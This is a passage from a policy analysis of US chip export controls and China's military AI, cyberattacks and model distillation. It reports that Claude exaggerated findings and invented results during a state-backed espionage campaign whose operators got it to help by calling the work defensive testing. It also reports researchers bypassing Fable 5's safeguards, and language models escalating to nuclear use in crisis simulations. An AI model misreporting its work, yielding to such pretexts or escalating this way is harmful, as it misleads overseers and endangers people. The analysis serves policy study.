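Training a frontier model takes the most computing power, but the PLA can leave that to others. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories develop China's most capable models, and the PLA adopts them once they are finished. A chip shortage can therefore affect the PLA directly, when its units try to buy hardware, and indirectly, when a civilian laboratory releases a model later or makes a weaker one.

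### What the PLA has tried to buy

The largest public count of purchases is WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them list a specific AI chip. Nvidia's A100, which Washington barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, and the H100 in 58. The A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules, appear in 70 and 17 records respectively.

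These are counts of records rather than chips. Some of the tenders failed, and some of the A100 records could date from before the ban. One record can also cover a large order. The National University of Defense Technology, which has been on an American trade blacklist since 2015, awarded the biggest contract, about $55 million for a cluster of 474 servers. If each server held eight chips as powerful as an H100, the cluster would have about 3,800 chips and less than 0.2% of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted for China in April 2026.

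WireScreen found 374 suppliers, ranging from listed companies to one-person shells, some of which had switched from food trading to chip distribution in a day. Military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands so the purchase would look domestic. The logistics force rented time on chips in a commercial data centre inside China, so there was no shipment for customs officers to stop.

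McFaul and Bresnick also report hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but say they cannot judge the scale of its use. Their records probably overlap with WireScreen's, so adding the two counts would probably count some requests twice. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes, some of which had obscured their military ties, bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each.

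The records leave little doubt that parts of the PLA want American chips and sometimes get them. They also contain evidence that the controls cause problems, including failed tenders and supplier shortages, but they can't show how much military work the PLA has delayed or abandoned as a result.

### Whether the controls can hold the PLA back

Nvidia's Huang argued in a July 2025 television interview that the PLA does not need his company's chips. He said that China already had plenty of computing capacity and that its military would not rely on American technology, because Washington could restrict it at any time (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*). The procurement records contradict him on the PLA's preferences, but he has a good point about capacity. The known orders are tiny compared with China's total supply, and Beijing could put the PLA first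 and leave civilian companies to bear the shortage.

Nvidia responded to WireScreen's findings by saying that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than appear in the records (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*). That may be true of training a frontier model, but the PLA can download one that is already trained and run it on two chips. Small purchases can therefore still be useful to the PLA, and they are the hardest to stop, since sixteen H100s fit into two servers. The controls are more likely to limit uses that need thousands of chips, such as running many copies of a large model continuously. Bresnick himself calls the controls a delaying tactic and doubts that they would set back all of China's military AI.

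Triolo objects that the controls target the wrong organisations. He wrote in The Cairo Review that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the military. This matters less than he suggests, because the PLA can use an open-weight model without its developer's help. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. McFaul and Bresnick describe one request in which a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Commercial suppliers matter too. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 organisations among the winners of 2,857 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024.

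Triolo is more persuasive about foreign data centres. He sees no evidence that military-linked Chinese companies would send sensitive data abroad for processing, and the rented chips in WireScreen's example were in China. The November 2026 rule on remote access would therefore affect the PLA mainly by slowing the civilian laboratories whose models it adopts. That delay may be short, because the Institute for Progress's figures imply that halving those laboratories' compute would set their models back about three months, no longer than the PLA allows for a typical small AI project.

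The controls might also leave the PLA with chips that it trusts more. Responding to the procurement findings, Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that the controls have built up Huawei. Castro heads a Washington think tank whose supporters include corporations. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters had found PLA-affiliated organisations seeking and using Huawei chips. A military that runs on Chinese chips no longer has to fear that Washington will cut off its supply or hide a backdoor in the hardware.

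Bresnick replies that strict controls would now add little to Beijing's long-standing drive for self-sufficiency. Huang's own reasoning also weakens the objection, because if no military will depend on a rival's chips, the PLA would have moved to Chinese ones eventually, whatever Washington did. Its continued orders for Nvidia hardware suggest the move is incomplete. But Bresnick cites reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, far more than any order in the records would require. Once those chips and their software are good enough for military work, a ban on Nvidia's chips would do little to stop the PLA from equipping itself.

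On this evidence, the controls probably slow the PLA's large-scale use of language models and simulation somewhat, but hardly affect its use of small models in drones and sensors.

### Whether slower military AI means less danger

Automation can make a crisis move so fast that nobody has time to notice a mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing to build AI increases this danger by speeding up the automation of warfare. If a shortage of chips means Chinese staff officers have to read reports themselves, they may have more time to recognise a false alarm.

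The PLA has a stronger motive than most militaries to rely on decision-support systems, because Chinese strategists distrust its inexperienced officers. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on these systems could increase the risk of miscalculation. Some of the systems would interpret world events from public sources, so an American attempt to signal restraint might reach Chinese commanders only after software had classified it. The PLA has also asked for tools to make deepfakes, and Bresnick thinks these could cause unintended escalation when combined with automated advice.

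But a military that feels weaker may field AI systems before they are reliable. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles that Chinese officers, engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022, and reports a belief among such experts that AI offers China a unique chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it. A government that shares this belief and sees its rival pulling ahead has a reason to hurry. *The Triple Risk* suggests that automated nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

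A shortage could also make the systems worse. Testing takes compute, and a unit with few chips may have to use a smaller model or test it less. The PLA's deadlines of three to six months could reflect such shortcuts, but they could equally reflect cheap experiments that nobody intends to use in a war. There is no direct evidence that the controls have led the PLA to cut corners or to hand more decisions to machines.

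The effect of the controls on escalation depends on which military uses of AI they delay. Better identification of ships could prevent an attack on the wrong vessel, but better detection of submarines could make Washington fear for its nuclear deterrent. Neither necessarily needs many advanced chips. The controls can more easily delay decision aids built on large models, at least if the PLA wants to use them throughout its forces. These aids are also the systems most likely to mislead a commander about a rival's intentions, so the possibility of delaying them is the best reason to think that the controls reduce the danger of escalation. This assumes that the PLA will wait for good decision aids and not settle for poor ones.

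### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues studied how language models might behave in such a role by putting them in charge of imaginary countries, with options ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones. But all of them escalated at first, and most produced rare outbursts of violence or nuclear use, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

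*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice a rule that simulated accidents raised a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

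In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. When there was a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. This fits the fear that time pressure makes automated advice more dangerous, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects.

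*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers on a single decision, and they recommended nuclear use far less often. The test used 151 expert-written scenarios, with real countries in the decision-maker's role, and collected 380,560 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Recommendations to threaten nuclear use ranged from 8% to 22%.

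Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because the first figure counts games and the second counts single answers. A game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions on average. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. The set-up probably explains the rest. Payne's models were playing to win, one of the two leaders was designed to be risk-tolerant, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

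*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much the wording can matter. Nine models advised a country that could win at once by destroying a defenceless opponent, with no risk of retaliation. In the version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. The Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max launched in at least 83% of runs in every version. Touchent did not test Chinese, the language PLA officers would presumably use with such a system, and Jensen and colleagues tested only English.

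The results also show no distinctively Chinese pattern. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, DeepSeek was among the models that chose nuclear threats most often, but Baidu's ERNIE, which is also Chinese, chose nuclear options least often of all eight models.

These experiments are weak evidence about real command. No staff officers could question the models' advice, and no leader had to live with the result. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and they note that China is one of seven nuclear-armed states that have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. Most of the systems the PLA has requested do narrower jobs, such as tracking ships. The experiments also did not compare a well-equipped military with one short of chips, so they do not show whether a shortage makes escalation more or less likely.

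Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek's answers agreed for only 25%, and on 42% of the prompts it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency is a reason to distrust a single answer. Repeating a question would expose it, but five runs take five times the compute, so a headquarters short of chips may be more tempted to act on the first answer.

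## Whether fewer chips weaken Chinese cyberattacks

Many cyberattacks begin with a flaw in software and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash a machine or take control of it. Finding a new flaw in well-tested software used to take rare skill, but language models can now do much of the work. Patel argued for the chip controls on the grounds that a shortage of training compute delays China in getting such a model, and a shortage of inference compute limits how many copies China can use in attacks at once.

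The number of copies of a model an attacker can run matters because most attempts to find a flaw fail. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers had the model rate each file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. They then started many copies, each on a different file, and had a final copy check the reports and discard trivial ones. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the worst flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. An attacker with a tenth of the chips would have to search a tenth as many files or take ten times as long.

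### What Claude Mythos found, and who could repair it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had by then found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

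The model was also much better than its predecessor at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Chinese laboratories can therefore expect to develop the same skill by making better general models.

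Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks on their repairs and planned to work with smaller banks next, according to AsiaOne's May report, *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

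Repairs went much more slowly than discoveries. At the April launch, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had told the maintainers of open-source software about 530 serious flaws, and they had repaired 75. On 9 June, two months after the first announcement, the company publicly released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as its new Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards against misuse. Most of the reported flaws were probably still open then. On 2 November, a public tally by Anthropic (2026) showed 629 repairs for 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, and those repairs protect only the users who install them.

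Human labor limited how fast flaws were repaired. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies moved faster on their own code. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable, publicly available model, to repair more than 2,100 in three weeks.

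The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic withholds the details others need to check this. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, which counts against his denial. Schneier also complained that almost nothing had been repaired, which was fair and still largely true five months later.

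Anthropic's own lead was also short, as OpenAI caught up in about two months at most. GPT-5.5 was publicly available by mid-June, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it slightly ahead of Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, with 71.4% against 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Chip controls on China do not lengthen Anthropic's lead over other American companies, although Washington can supervise those companies more easily than Chinese ones.

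### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred every foreign national from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify some software flaws.

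According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Foreign partners in the Mythos programme were still waiting for access to be extended.

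The suspension lasted less than three weeks and left Anthropic's other models available, so it probably did little direct harm. But it showed that a head start helps only the defenders to whom Anthropic and the American government give access. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and recommends that such countries negotiate guarantees of access. Without those guarantees, a longer American lead might do little for Taiwan or Thailand, where Chinese hackers have already used AI to attack governments and companies.

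### How much a head start protects: an illustration

Suppose defenders get a dangerous model first and use it to repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. If attackers get an equally good model *t* months later, the share of systems still exposed is (1/2)^(t/3). A three-month lead leaves 50% exposed, and a nine-month lead leaves 12.5%. The Institute for Progress's estimates imply that halving China's compute would add about three months to the American lead. In this illustration, extending the lead from six months to nine would halve the number of exposed systems.

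The table also shows what happens if owners never repair a fifth of the systems. Its last column applies to an attacker who wants to enter a network of 20 systems, each with the exposure in the second column, and needs only one of them to be open.

| Lead | Exposed, if owners repair every system eventually | Exposed, if owners never repair a fifth | Chance that at least one of 20 systems is open |
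|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 6 months | 25% | 40% | 99.7% |
| 9 months | 12.5% | 30% | 93% |
| 12 months | 6.25% | 25% | 72% |

Old systems limit what any lead can achieve. Some run software whose maker no longer exists, or do jobs their owners cannot risk interrupting. If a fifth of systems are like this, that fifth stays exposed however long the lead lasts.

A large fall in exposure may not stop a determined attacker, as the last column shows. Extending the lead from three months to nine cuts exposure by three quarters, but the attacker still gets into the network 93% of the time. The calculation assumes the repairs are independent and one opening is enough to get in. Good internal barriers can stop an intruder who has entered through one machine, so the chance of serious damage is lower.

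The assumption that half of the systems are repaired every three months may also be too optimistic. Maintainers had repaired 12% of the flaws on Anthropic's November tally. If they had known about the flaws for four months on average, which is a guess, the number of open flaws would halve every 21 months. At that pace, a three-month lead leaves 91% exposed and a nine-month lead 74%. The tally may make repairs look slower than they are, because some reports could be false alarms and Anthropic may miss quiet repairs. But it counts a repair when the maintainer publishes it, which can be long before users install it.

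Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that much real damage comes from flaws that are already public but that many users have not yet patched. Publishing a patch can even help attackers until users install it, because it shows where the flaw was.

The lead can also end before Chinese hackers have a model trained in China. Hackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and run it where its developer can't monitor it. AISI found that the best open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In the original illustration, a four-month lead leaves 40% exposed and a seven-month lead leaves 20%. Stealing an American model's weights could end the lead at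 once.

### Whether China had already passed the threshold

Huang told Patel in April that China had long had enough compute to build the kind of model Patel feared. He argued that today's models were largely trained on Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and that the chips China can make are essentially as good. In the months after April, the models that Chinese laboratories had released were well short of Mythos Preview in the available tests, but those tests do not measure what China could build.

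Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, is the clearest case. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model receives a known flaw and has to develop an exploit (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

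The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network in a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

Neither test shows what would happen in a real attack. TechInformed notes that the simulated network had no defenders and that noisy commands carried no penalty. NIST states that the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A hacker choosing between the models as sold would therefore find a smaller gap than the scores suggest.

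Other tests also find a gap, though they differ on its size:

- AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models. On simulated networks, open-weight models were about seven months behind, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer scenarios.
- CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind across several subjects, including cybersecurity. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the overall gap is steady, while CAISI sees it widening.
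- The private testing company behind Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 at long attacks, but it solved nothing in the hardest set.
- The newest comparison puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

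Huang was therefore wrong in April if he meant that China had a released model as dangerous as Mythos Preview, but he may well have been right that it had the compute to train one. With a lag of six or seven months, China would have an equivalent model in October or November 2026, so the shortage of chips would have delayed the danger by months. That is enough time to repair at least three quarters of vulnerable systems in the first version of the illustration, but about a fifth at the pace of Anthropic's tally.

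Any single threshold also misses the harm weaker models can do. A model that cannot find a new flaw in OpenBSD can still search the internet for machines with known flaws, and hackers already use models this way.

### Documented attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported the first known large espionage campaign that an AI had mostly carried out itself. The company attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and governments, and told the model the work was defensive testing. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in for a few decisions. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work.

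Chip controls could not have prevented this campaign, because the attackers used a model that an American company, Anthropic, ran on its own computers. Anthropic could see what they were doing and stop them, which no developer can do when someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine. A chip shortage at home could give Chinese hackers a reason to use American services, where they are easier to catch.

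In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io discovered servers in Hong Kong from which Chinese hackers had used both Claude Code, an American tool, and a Chinese model from DeepSeek. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the hackers broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and also attacked targets in Taiwan. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions suspected Chinese autonomous attacks against several government organisations in an unnamed Asian country by mid-August, but does not identify a model.

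TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, has the most direct evidence that Chinese state groups use Chinese models. It obtained logs and scripts from government-affiliated hackers showing that they used DeepSeek at several stages of their operations. It also found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI (NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*). The increase may have other causes, and TeamT5 could not always tell which model the hackers had used. The chip controls were in force at the time and did not prevent the increase, though attacks might have grown faster without them.

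In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that every AI-based attack now seen comes from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. TeamT5's logs and the Hong Kong servers support the narrower claim that hackers use Chinese models in real attacks. Bessent's broader claim is false. A group that TeamT5 tracks used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company, a Chinese seller of hacking tools used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and the Hong Kong servers also held evidence of Claude Code.

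Using a model also doesn't guarantee that an attack works. A hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai let a DeepSeek-based agent choose targets and attack them on its own. The agent set up a server wrongly and exposed his files, which Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, then examined. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes him as an opportunist working alone. Unit 42 estimated that the agent did in minutes what would take a person hundreds of hours, but all of its attacks failed. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded three times (Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026)).

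### How many copies China could run

The strongest evidence that compute limits Chinese hackers is their choice of model. Researchers told Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, that they had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3 and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. DeepSeek's models are weaker but cheaper, and have few safeguards. If more chips made Kimi K3 cheap, some of these hackers would presumably switch to it.

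A government faces a looser limit. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each, or the memory of 35 H100s. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy can serve 50 hacking agents at once. A thousand agents would then need 20 copies on 700 chips, slightly fewer than a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence under the November 2026 rule. A million agents would need 700,000 chips, a quarter of all the compute that ChinaTalk counted for China in April. On these assumptions, the Chinese state could run a few thousand agents despite the controls, but the controls can keep Chinese hackers from running a million, as Patel hoped.

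Damage would grow more slowly than the number of agents. People have to check what the agents report, because agents can make up findings, as Claude did in 2025. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Scale helps attackers most when they can accept many failures, as in fraud or broad espionage.

The attacks most likely to cause an armed conflict depend less on scale. One successful attack on a power grid could be enough, so the model's skill matters more than the number of copies. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts, again without defenders. The best argument that the controls protect against cyber escalation is that they would delay Chinese hackers' access to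 such a model. But the delay would probably last only months, and industrial systems, which often stay in service for decades, are among the slowest to repair.

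## Whether the controls provoke theft, copying and sabotage

The controls may delay China by months, but that delay disappears if Chinese spies steal an American model or a Chinese laboratory copies enough of its capabilities. Critics argue that the controls make both more likely, because a country that cannot buy the best chips has more to gain from stealing their designs or taking models that others have trained on them. Any such act also gives Washington a reason to retaliate.

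### What a shortage of chips makes worth taking

The argument that the controls provoke theft is strongest where what is stolen can replace computing power. Chip designs replace little by themselves, because somebody has to manufacture the chips, and SMIC lacks the machines to make Nvidia's. Manufacturing secrets would help China more. Stolen model parameters save the whole cost of training, but the thief still needs chips to run the model, so a chip shortage makes the theft more tempting while limiting how much the thief can use the model.

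Distillation is the most direct substitute for compute. A former Alibaba engineer explained its appeal to Reuters, whose investigation appears in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Once an American model has answered a difficult question, a Chinese team short of chips can train its own model on the answer. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. They warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

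Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that the controls and the copying each lead to more of the other. When foreign chips are scarce, companies turn to Chinese computing power, which local governments subsidise. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of computing costs to users of Chinese chips and 30% to others. Companies then need strong models to qualify for more state support, and distilling American models is one way to build them. The distillation leads Washington to consider tighter controls, and the cycle starts again. Sun concedes that companies may distil leading American models simply because they are easy to reach online.

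### Espionage against chipmakers

Proofpoint, an American security company, has the most specific evidence of a rise in chip espionage. Its report *Phish and Chips* describes campaigns by three Chinese state-sponsored groups against Taiwan's semiconductor industry between March and June 2025. One group posed as a graduate student looking for work and emailed recruiters from hacked Taiwanese university accounts, attaching files that gave the hackers control of the recipient's computer. Another pretended to be an investment firm and approached bank analysts who follow Taiwanese chipmakers. The third sent fake security warnings to a chip company to steal passwords. Proofpoint does not report that any of them obtained a chip design.

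Before March 2025, Proofpoint had seen only sporadic attacks on Taiwan's chip industry. It thinks the increase since then probably reflects Beijing's drive to become self-sufficient in chips, which American and Taiwanese export controls have made more urgent. Mark Kelly, a Proofpoint researcher, said the company had never before seen attacks on some of the targets, according to Insurance Journal's *China-Linked Hackers Target Taiwan's Chip Industry With Increasing Attacks* (2025).

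The timing of the campaigns only loosely matches that of the controls. The controls were almost two and a half years old when the campaigns began, and Washington did not stop sales of the H20 until April 2025. The group that collected passwords had already attacked the same company in November 2024. The AI boom had made knowledge of chips more valuable to everyone. Some of the increase may reflect a change of method, since Proofpoint noticed newer groups taking up phishing while established ones moved to other ways of breaking in.

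Chinese hackers also targeted chip companies long before the controls. Between late 2015 and mid-2016 they broke into semiconductor firms in the United States and elsewhere, as Lawfare noted at the time, even though almost any Chinese company could then buy American chips. The controls may have made chipmakers a higher priority for hackers who were already targeting them.

### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

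American complaints about distillation grew during 2026. In February, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had exchanged 16 million messages with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reports. In April, the White House accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of copying on an "industrial scale". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes the White House's concern that the copying lets these groups release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

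On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams and sent requests through "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide a user's location.

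The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was barely available before Kimi K3 came out in July, so Moonshot would have had a few weeks at most to copy it. Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, which suggests that hurried copying transfers some skills much better than others.

The advisory contains careless errors. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released in August 2025 or later. The American companies' complaints support the main accusation, though these companies compete with the ones they accuse.

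China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. It called distillation a neutral and common technique, said American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and accused Washington of defending a monopoly on computing power, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*. The technique is common, as the ministry says, and NDTV notes that it is not illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and a company that hides its location to get around those terms presumably knows they apply.

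None of this shows that the chip controls caused the copying. American companies with far more chips also use distillation because it saves money. Beijing has its own reason to encourage it, since factories need small, cheap models, and a January 2026 policy package supports distillation for industry. The engineer's account does suggest that scarcity makes distillation more attractive. Sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. An American official called it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

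### The promise of 2015

If denying China chips encourages theft, Washington might do better to seek a promise not to steal. It obtained one on 25 September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its companies compete (Jones Day, *U.S. and China Agree to Collaborate in Addressing Cyber Theft Scourge*, 2015). The agreement did not cover spying for military or political purposes. The two governments also set up a twice-yearly high-level dialogue to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

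The security company FireEye tracked 72 suspected Chinese hacking groups before and after the agreement. It counted more than 70 break-ins in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Nearly half of the drop came before the agreement. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) attributes the decline to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers, and American pressure. The United States charged five PLA officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and Obama publicly threatened further measures just before Xi's visit.

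ChinaTalk's estimate that the agreement lasted perhaps three months looks too pessimistic, since FireEye still counted very few break-ins eight months later. But FireEye could count only the break-ins it saw, and the number would also have fallen if hackers had become more careful. At least 13 groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

The restraint did not last. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two hackers it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with stealing from technology companies, and American officials said that China had broken its promise. The chip controls came almost four years later, so they cannot have caused the breakdown. The tariff war that began in 2018 may have contributed.

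The episode suggests that a promise backed by the threat of punishment can reduce theft for a time. Denying China chips does more to limit the damage if the promise fails, because a thief without chips can do less with a stolen model. A similar promise today would also have to settle whether distillation counts as theft. The agencies allege only that the Chinese government probably knew about it, which falls short of the "support" that the 2015 text forbids. A narrower understanding may be possible. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

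### From detection to interference

Theft or copying can start a wider conflict only if the victim notices it, and distillation is hard to tell from heavy ordinary use. Anthropic's figures imply an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per fraudulent account, so individual accounts may not stand out. Companies look instead for patterns such as round-the-clock use or many accounts that behave alike, but they can still mistake an innocent customer for a copier.

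The victim then has to decide who is responsible. One group in Proofpoint's report used a hacking tool that Proofpoint had previously seen only one Chinese state group use, but other details differed, and Proofpoint tracks the two separately. With distillation, it may be easier to identify the company responsible than to determine the government's role. A response aimed at Beijing could therefore punish it for something a private company did on its own.

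Distillation could lead to sanctions. Sun discusses proposals to blacklist Chinese companies that do it, freeze their assets and prosecute offenders. China's Commerce Ministry has warned that it will retaliate if Washington uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

Washington has also recommended a form of covert interference. Its September advisory tells American companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the companies can limit the depth of the reasoning shown or silently switch the user to a weaker model. Once they confirm malicious copying, they can change the answers without telling the user.

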